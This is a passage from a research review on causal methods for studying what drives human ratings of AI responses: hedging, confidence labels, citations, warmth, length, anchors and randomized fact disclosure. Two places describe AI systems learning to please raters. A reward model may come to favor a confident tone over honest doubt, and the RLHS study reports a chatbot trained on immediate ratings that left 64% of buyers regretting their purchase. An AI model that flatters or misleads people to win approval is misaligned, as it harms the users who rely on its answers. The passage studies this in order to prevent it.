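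They report that this made confidence intervals about 40% narrower, which is hard to explain. If predictions and ratings have correlation $\rho$, even the best choice of $\lambda$ can't shrink an interval below $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times its original width. A 40% reduction therefore needs a correlation of about 0.8. In the researchers' own comparison of prediction methods, the model behind these results had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which would make intervals about 4% narrower. The gap could arise if the model was trained on the same ratings it was later used to predict, since this would make it look too accurate and the intervals too narrow. The intervals based on human ratings alone are safer. For the comparison of the two Claude models, that interval runs from −4.0% to 11.8%, which includes zero.

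Voluntary rating could also bias the results. Rated sessions contained noticeably more messages than unrated ones, which suggests that engaged users are more likely to rate. Among rated sessions, those with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4. If the model affects how long people stay, it probably also affects who rates. Chen and colleagues could check this by comparing the share of each model's sessions that received a rating.

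### Agreement, conflicts and limits

| Study | What the researchers varied | Kind of effect | Prospects for an instrumental estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Hidden instruction about tone | Instruction | Good for perceived assertiveness, apart from refusals |
| Li and Aral | Links, highlighting and other display elements | Exact edit | Unnecessary for the display elements |
| Ding and colleagues | Number and relevance of citations | Exact edit | Good for the effect of finding an irrelevant link |
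| Warren and colleagues | Confidence and source indicators | Mostly exact edit | Needs a measure of who noticed |
| Yazan and colleagues, web search | Warm rewrite | Bundle | Needs plain agreement rates |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Warm tone and tailoring | Bundle | Possible, but exclusion is doubtful |
| Chen and colleagues | Model, planning and memory | Bundle | Possible for planning |

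The results agree most about signs of authority. An assertive tone, a reference link and a high-confidence label all made people judge answers as more reliable, whether or not they were. Signs of doubt had the opposite effect. Cautious responses got the lowest quality scores, orange highlighting reduced trust, and low-confidence indicators reduced perceived accuracy. This pattern appears both with instructions that change many features of an answer and with edits that change only one, so it doesn't depend on one method. A reward model trained on such judgments could learn to favor a confident tone over an honest expression of doubt.

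The studies conflict on whether bad citations matter. Random links lowered trust in one experiment, while broken and invented links did no measurable harm in another. Anyone who looks at a link about an unrelated topic can see that it is wrong, but an invented reference can seem relevant until someone tries to open it. The participants' tasks also differed, and people who typed their own questions may have cared more about the sources.

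Warmth gives the least consistent results. It increased agreement with a chatbot's factual answers but made a general argument against experts less persuasive. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study preferred a moderate amount of relationship-seeking. The studies measured different outcomes and produced warmth in different ways, so the word may refer to several features that should have separate names. None of these results reliably predicts how a different warm instruction would affect ratings.

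The participants and tasks in these studies limit what a developer can learn from them. Four of the seven studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research. Most participants in the controlled experiments judged answers to questions they had not asked, and a person who takes the blood-pressure drug would probably read its dose more carefully. Several experiments used very few texts. In the study of confidence labels, all the results about medical answers come from one question about one drug, so they may reflect that question more than medicine in general.

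Short tasks can also exaggerate or miss effects. The participants who rated a single screenshot had no chance to learn that a confident label was often wrong. Effects can fade with use, as the appeal of relationship-seeking models did in Kirk and colleagues' four-week study. Even within one session, an effect on opinions may not extend to decisions. In the flood experiment, the assistant's style changed how confident people were in the experts, but it had no detectable effect on how many switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved it switched.

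A trust scale also measures something narrower than approval. In interviews before Warren and colleagues' experiment, all eight participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and several said that a warning would help them decide when to check an answer. In the experiment, low-confidence indicators made answers seem less accurate. These findings are consistent, because a warning is meant to lower trust in a doubtful answer. An analyst who interpreted the lower score as a dislike of warnings would advise the developer to remove a feature that people had asked for.

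## Separating what raters perceive from what they value

Even if the hedging study's estimate is correct and hedging lowers ratings by 0.6 points among compliers, the estimate doesn't show why. Some raters may find hedged prose tiresome. Others may not mind the hedge but take it as a sign that the answer is wrong. Still others may not notice the hedge, score the answer lower because it felt weaker, and disown that score if someone pointed out the cause.

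A developer should respond differently in each case. Raters who find hedges tiresome want fewer of them. Raters who treat a hedge as evidence of error want accurate answers and may still value the warning. Raters who would disown their scores don't want the developer to act on those scores. The developer could use other kinds of data to distinguish these explanations.

| Reason for the lower rating | Rater knows the answer is correct | Rater overlooks the hedge | Rater learns that the hedge lowered the score |
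|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes hedges | Penalty remains | No penalty | Keeps the score |
| Takes a hedge as a sign of error | Penalty disappears | No penalty | Keeps the score, unless the answer proves correct |
| Reacts without noticing | Penalty may remain | Penalty remains | Wants to change the score |

Length raises the same question, because a rater may enjoy longer answers, take length as a sign of accuracy, or reward length without realizing it.

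### The feature in the text as an instrument

Researchers can ask raters whether they noticed a hedge, but comparing the ratings of those who did with the ratings of those who didn't is confounded, even if the texts were assigned at random. Careful readers, for example, notice more hedges and may also be stricter. An appendix to *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* addresses this by using the feature in the text as an instrument for the feature as raters perceive it.

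As before, $D$ marks the feature (here a hedge) and $B$ is the rest of the text. $\tilde D_i(d,b)$ is 1 if rater $i$ would notice a hedge in a text with those contents, and $Y_i(\tilde d, d, b)$ is the rating. The method keeps the earlier requirements of random assignment and separability and adds three assumptions:

1. Perception: what a rater notices depends on $D$ and $B$, though two raters may perceive the same text differently.
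2. Monotonicity: $\tilde D_i(1,b) \ge \tilde D_i(0,b)$ for every rater, with a strict inequality for some. Nobody notices a hedge only when there isn't one.
3. Exclusion: $Y_i(\tilde d, 1, b) = Y_i(\tilde d, 0, b)$. A hedge affects the rating only if the rater notices it.

If $f$ is a summary of the rest of the text, learned from the model's activations, the effect of noticing is

$$\beta = \frac{E\big[E(Y \mid D{=}1, f) - E(Y \mid D{=}0, f)\big]}{E\big[E(\tilde D \mid D{=}1, f) - E(\tilde D \mid D{=}0, f)\big]}.$$

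The outer averages run over all the texts. The numerator is the effect of the hedge on ratings, and the denominator is its effect on noticing, both adjusted for whatever else differs between hedged and unhedged texts. The compliers are now raters who notice a hedge when it is there and don't imagine one when it isn't. The estimate doesn't cover raters who read doubt into everything or who overlook hedges. A rater can be a complier for a blunt hedge but not for a subtle one.

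If the researcher can add the hedge by an exact edit, no summary is necessary. Suppose 4,000 raters each see one answer, which includes a hedging sentence for half of the raters, and then say whether the answer sounded unsure.

| | No hedge | Hedge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who say the answer sounded unsure | 15% | 55% | +40 points |
| Mean rating | 6.20 | 6.00 | −0.20 |

The effect of noticing the hedge is $-0.20/0.40 = -0.50$ points among the 40% of raters who are compliers. Another 15% would find the answer unsure with or without it, and 45% would never notice it. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 0.16.

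The −0.50 is relevant to a developer who plans to make existing hedges easier to see, but only if the people who start noticing them react as the compliers do.

### Unnoticed influence, halo effects and priming

The paper acknowledges that exclusion may not be credible, because a feature can influence people who don't notice it. This is a serious limitation because the researcher wants to test unnoticed influence as one of the explanations, but the method assumes it doesn't happen. If the hedge lowers every rating by 0.10 points whether or not the rater notices it, noticing accounts for only the other 0.10. The true effect of noticing is then $-0.10/0.40 = -0.25$, half the estimate.

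One check is to use hedges so mild that almost nobody reports noticing them, such as "usually" in the middle of a sentence. If ratings still fall, the wording is influencing people who don't notice it. But the drop would be small, so detecting it would take a very large sample, and finding none wouldn't rule out an unnoticed effect of stronger hedges.

Raters may also describe an answer as confident simply because they like it, which psychologists call a halo effect. If the liking comes from the rater's mood or from the rest of the text, it is equally common in both conditions and doesn't bias the estimate. The estimate is biased if the hedge itself lowers the rating and raters then call the answer unsure because they rated it low. If 5 of the 40 points in the first stage came about this way, the denominator should be 0.35 and the effect of noticing would be −0.57.

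To limit halo effects, a researcher might first ask raters what they noticed and then ask for a score. But the first question would draw their attention to hedges and could change the score, an effect known as priming. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* suggests asking what they noticed after they give the score, and for the wider problem it refers readers to *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023). That paper studies a related case, in which a researcher wants to know whether a treatment works differently for different people and has to decide when to measure the trait that distinguishes them. It compares measuring the trait before the treatment, after it, or at one of those times chosen at random, and derives bounds on the difference in effect under each design.

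Randomizing when raters answer the question about hedges would also be useful. If half of them answer it before giving a score and half afterwards, the difference between the two groups' average scores shows how much answering the question first affects the score.

The formula requires only averages, so the researcher can also have one random group rate the answers and another report what it noticed. Then neither task can influence the other. However, people whose only task is to look for doubt will find more of it than raters do. If they report it in 70% of hedged answers and 20% of the others, the first stage becomes 0.50 and the estimate shrinks to −0.40.

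### Whether raters can explain their ratings

Asking people why they gave a rating is even less dependable than asking what they noticed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then, after a swap, praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

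The experiment shows that people can give sincere reasons for a choice they didn't make, so a stated reason is weak evidence about what caused a rating. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page displayed only one response, so participants had to remember two unfamiliar texts, and most people trust a website to record their answers correctly. Some participants who hadn't reported a swap still gave justifications that fitted their original choice.

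Some ratings may not reflect any settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish four kinds of response to a rating task:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one, for example about a routine greeting.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant.
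- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings, and it predicts what the person actually chooses.

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions later, rewording them and changing the order. When they dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that people repeat strong preferences more consistently than weak ones. Ten people repeated their choices between responses after three days. They favored the same response 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better, but only 58.6% if slightly better.

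Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. If people with no opinion tend to pick the longer response, lengthening a response raises its chance of winning, and a large experiment will estimate that effect precisely. Repeating the questions would expose people who choose haphazardly, but not people who always pick the longer response without thinking, because their answers would be consistent.

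### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want from AI with what they reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 participants first rated how important seven attributes, such as factuality, safety and creativity, were to them. In each later conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses by 21 models.

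If stated priorities guide ratings, people who say they care more about factuality should reward it more. To test this, the researchers measured each attribute in three ways. The first and simplest was a property of the text. For factuality, this was the number of figures and capitalized words per hundred words. The second combined twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' perceptions. The third was other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response, rather than anything about the response itself.

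The table shows how many more rating points people gave for an attribute when they had rated it one standard deviation more important, relative to their other priorities. The figures are averages over the seven attributes.

| Measure of the attribute | Each measure alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Text property | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Others' perception of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

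People who said they valued factuality thus gave higher scores to models that others found factual, but not to responses with more names and numbers. They may value qualities as they perceive them and not care about the properties that programmers count. But the text measures were crude. The count of figures and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual participants found a response, and even length was more closely related. The near-zero result in the first row could therefore reflect bad measures as easily as a gap between what people say they value and how they score responses.

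The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Participants raised the subject in written comments. For each standard deviation increase in how often participants had asked for shorter answers in other conversations, the weight they gave length was 0.78 points lower. This held even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would probably do better to ask about length than about "helpfulness".

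After each conversation, participants also rated how well their favorite response had performed on each attribute and how much that attribute had mattered to their choice. The importance ratings closely tracked perceived performance (a standardized association of 0.55) but were almost unrelated to the text measures (0.03). People may know which perceptions drove their choices, but a halo effect or after-the-fact justification would produce the same pattern, because participants gave both ratings together, about a response they had already chosen.

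Participants differed in their taste for length. The weight on length averaged 0.23 on a standardized scale and varied across people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses, the same share that Fradkin and colleagues estimated for Arena. Identifying those people was much harder. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and the weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02.

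Personal information did little to improve predictions of choices. A model without it correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of responses. No kind of personal information added more than 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. This result applies to short histories and these particular methods, and it doesn't show that everyone wants the same thing.

None of these results securely establishes causation, because nobody randomized the features. Even among responses to the same prompt, the longer one may be more complete. Later turns come closer to an experiment, since participants rated two samples from the same model that differed by chance. The association with length in those turns was only 1.84 points. Confounding may not explain the whole drop, because later turns differ from opening ones in other ways, and the smaller figure still includes the effects of other features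 that vary with length.

The stronger result for perceptions is also open to doubt. The averages combine many people's judgments, so they are more reliable than a measure from one text. They cover only responses that participants had chosen, and a model that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on all of them, with an average correlation of 0.92. Some of the result seems specific to the attributes, because pairing each priority with the wrong attribute eliminated the association. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies independently assessed attributes and concrete properties such as length, and asks people about both before they rate anything.

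The same data show why a perceived-feature instrument would be hard to use for factuality. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, to about the same degree. If a researcher randomized length as an instrument for perceived factuality, the estimate would also include the effect of seeming to cover more viewpoints.

### Why behavior needs a model of error

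Even if we knew exactly what people perceive, there would still be a gap between what they do and what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

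They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. An impulsive self moves on to the next item automatically with probability $p$. Otherwise a deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of doing something else. If the person visits at all, the expected number of items and the deliberate self's expected benefit are

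$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Suppose $v = 3$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0$. The person views two items on average and gets a benefit of 4. The platform then tests two changes, one that keeps the content interesting for longer, raising $q$ to 2/3, and one that makes it harder to stop, raising $p$ to 0.5. Both raise the average session from two items to three, but the first raises the benefit to 6 and the second lowers it to 3. A randomized test on session length can't distinguish them, however many users it includes. If the platform keeps raising $p$, sessions grow until $p = 0.8$, where the person views six items and gets no benefit. Beyond that point the person stops visiting.

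The argument also applies to ratings. Let $V_i(d)$ be how good the response really is for rater $i$, by whatever standard the researcher has adopted, and let $e_i(d)$ be the error in the rating:

$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) = \big[V_i(1) - V_i(0)\big] + \big[e_i(1) - e_i(0)\big].$$

An instrument estimates a feature's average total effect on ratings among compliers, which combines its effect on value with its effect on rater error. An estimated effect of −0.60 for hedging could be −0.60 in value and zero in error, or +0.10 in value and −0.70 in error. Random assignment removes bias from errors that would occur without the feature, such as a generous rater's inflated scores, but not from errors the feature causes. Separating the two effects requires an assumption about when raters make mistakes, or a measurement free of the same mistakes.

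Ratings have an advantage over session lengths because people give them after some thought. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend satisfaction surveys as one remedy. A platform could check whether satisfaction keeps rising with session length, or ask people how long they had wanted to stay. But surveys help only if the person can judge the result, and someone reading a confident answer about a drug dose often can't. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the ones that count, which is a reasonable ethical position but not one that behavior can establish.

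### Anchoring value in a trusted signal

One alternative to modeling every kind of error is to pick a single behavior whose meaning seems clear and use it to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call this behavior an anchor. On Twitter they chose the button "See less often" and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. The method relies on three assumptions about the anchor:

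1. It is sensitive to value. People are more or less likely to use it depending on whether they value the item, whatever else they have done.
2. It doesn't cause any of the other behaviors in the model.
3. Once someone has used it, what they did beforehand provides no further information about value.

The basic calculation is simple. If only people who don't value a tweet press the button, then among people who showed behavior $b$, such as clicking,

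$$P(\text{not valued} \mid b) = \frac{P(\text{button} \mid b)}{P(\text{button} \mid \text{not valued}, b)}.$$

Suppose 4% of people who click on a tweet press the button, and people in general press it on 10% of the tweets they don't value. The formula then implies that 40% of the clicked tweets were unwanted. But people often click to find out what a tweet is about before rejecting it, so those who click may press the button more often on tweets they don't value. If they press it on 20% of those tweets, only 20% of the clicked tweets were unwanted.

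This choice made a large difference in the researchers' data, which covered notifications to millions of users over three days. They started from a 50% chance that a user values a tweet. Their first two models make different assumptions from the third about how the behaviors are related.

| Assumption about the behaviors | Chance of value after a click | After a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, given value | 0% | 36% |
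| Some behaviors require others | 32% | 57% |
| Also, people click or open before pressing the button | 65% | 93% |

Milli and colleagues preferred the last version partly because its results made sense: every sign of interest raised the estimated chance that the user valued the item. This check is legitimate but weak, because they had added the extra links after seeing implausible results without them. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random. They present validation as a continuing process that should include interviews about why people press a button, comparisons with surveys, and attention to whether users complain or leave. Interviews can rule out plausible-looking anchors such as a "favorite", which may be a bookmark or a polite way to end a conversation.

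For AI responses, an anchor might be a user undoing a coding agent's edit or reporting that an answer was wrong. A researcher who randomizes hedging could estimate its effect on both the anchor and the rating. However, the randomized feature must affect the anchor only through value. People who read a hedged answer may feel less entitled to complain if it is wrong, so hedging could reduce complaints even if it helped nobody.

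### Adding a second randomization

A more direct approach is to randomize what raters know. The researcher assigns hedging as before and gives a random half of the raters a verified statement of whether the answer is correct. If raters penalize hedges because they take them as a sign of error, the penalty should be smaller among those who receive the statement.

Suppose each half provides 4,000 ratings, and the estimated effect of hedging is −0.60 without the facts and −0.15 with them. The difference of 0.45 is the part of the penalty that depended on raters not knowing the facts. Its standard error is about 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.80.

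The −0.15 is also an average. If three quarters of the answers are correct, it could combine a 0.40-point penalty on correct answers, where the hedge was unnecessary, with a 0.60-point bonus on wrong ones, where it was a useful warning. Raters with these views want hedges only on wrong answers, and a single number for hedging would hide that. Seeing the facts may also make raters pay more attention to accuracy than they otherwise would. Giving the other half an equally long statement about something irrelevant would not solve this, but both halves would then read the same amount.

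*RLHS* (2025) contains the closest existing study with ratings. In a simulated online marketplace, the researchers randomly assigned 200 participants to one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. Participants asked the chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated their satisfaction again.

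| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the facts | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Immediate ratings suggest that the two chatbots are equally good, while later ratings favor the second by about a point. Both comparisons are between randomly assigned groups, so they differ only in when people gave their ratings. But the researchers gave every buyer the facts rather than randomizing who received them. A general tendency to score lower the second time can't explain the result, since ratings of the second chatbot didn't fall. In the study of confidence labels, everyone also learned whether the answer was correct. Neither study has a group that rated twice without learning anything, and neither isolates a single feature of the responses.

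Other experiments have varied the information available to raters, but they measured something narrower than preference.

- *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people working alone with people who had an AI fact-checking assistant. They judged whether sentences were accurate.
- *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) provided different kinds of support, such as the full source article or an explanation by a language model, to help people decide whether AI answers were true.
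- Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, varied the type of explanation, the system's certainty and its correctness in a fact-checking task, and let people open the underlying evidence. They relied on that evidence in every condition, though less often when they also had a written explanation.

In the last study, people chose whether to look. Offering evidence to raters would likewise be an encouragement design, and the offer could serve as an instrument for whether they read the evidence.

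In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge. Participants compared short routes in a driving game with known rewards for moving, collecting coins and reaching a goal. Showing people the calculated value of each route, or training them to judge in a particular way, brought their choices close to the rule the researchers wanted them to follow. Rewording the question had weaker and less consistent effects. The game's rewards stayed the same throughout, so different choices didn't reflect different goals. This is evidence that the way a researcher asks can change the answer, but training people to follow a rule doesn't show which rule they would endorse.

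Researchers could also give raters more time. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule, either under time pressure or after a forced delay. They first did a practice round to get used to the pace. Combining such a delay with randomized hedging could show whether raters penalize hedging less when they have time to think, although they may not use that time to think. None of these experiments randomizes both a feature of AI responses and the facts or time people are given, and also asks for their overall preference.

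Giving raters facts and time still doesn't show whether they would disown a reaction they hadn't noticed. To test this, the researcher could tell a random half of the raters that hedging had lowered the scores they gave, then let everyone revise. Some people would change a score simply because the message seemed to call for it, so a comparison group should receive a similar message about a feature that had no effect, such as the font.

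*Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls the outcome of such a test reflective endorsement, the degree to which a person still supports what happened when they look back on it. The paper defines this relative to when the person is asked, because preferences change. A rater might defend a score an hour later but regret it after a month of relying on the answer, so the researcher has to decide which of those judgments to count.
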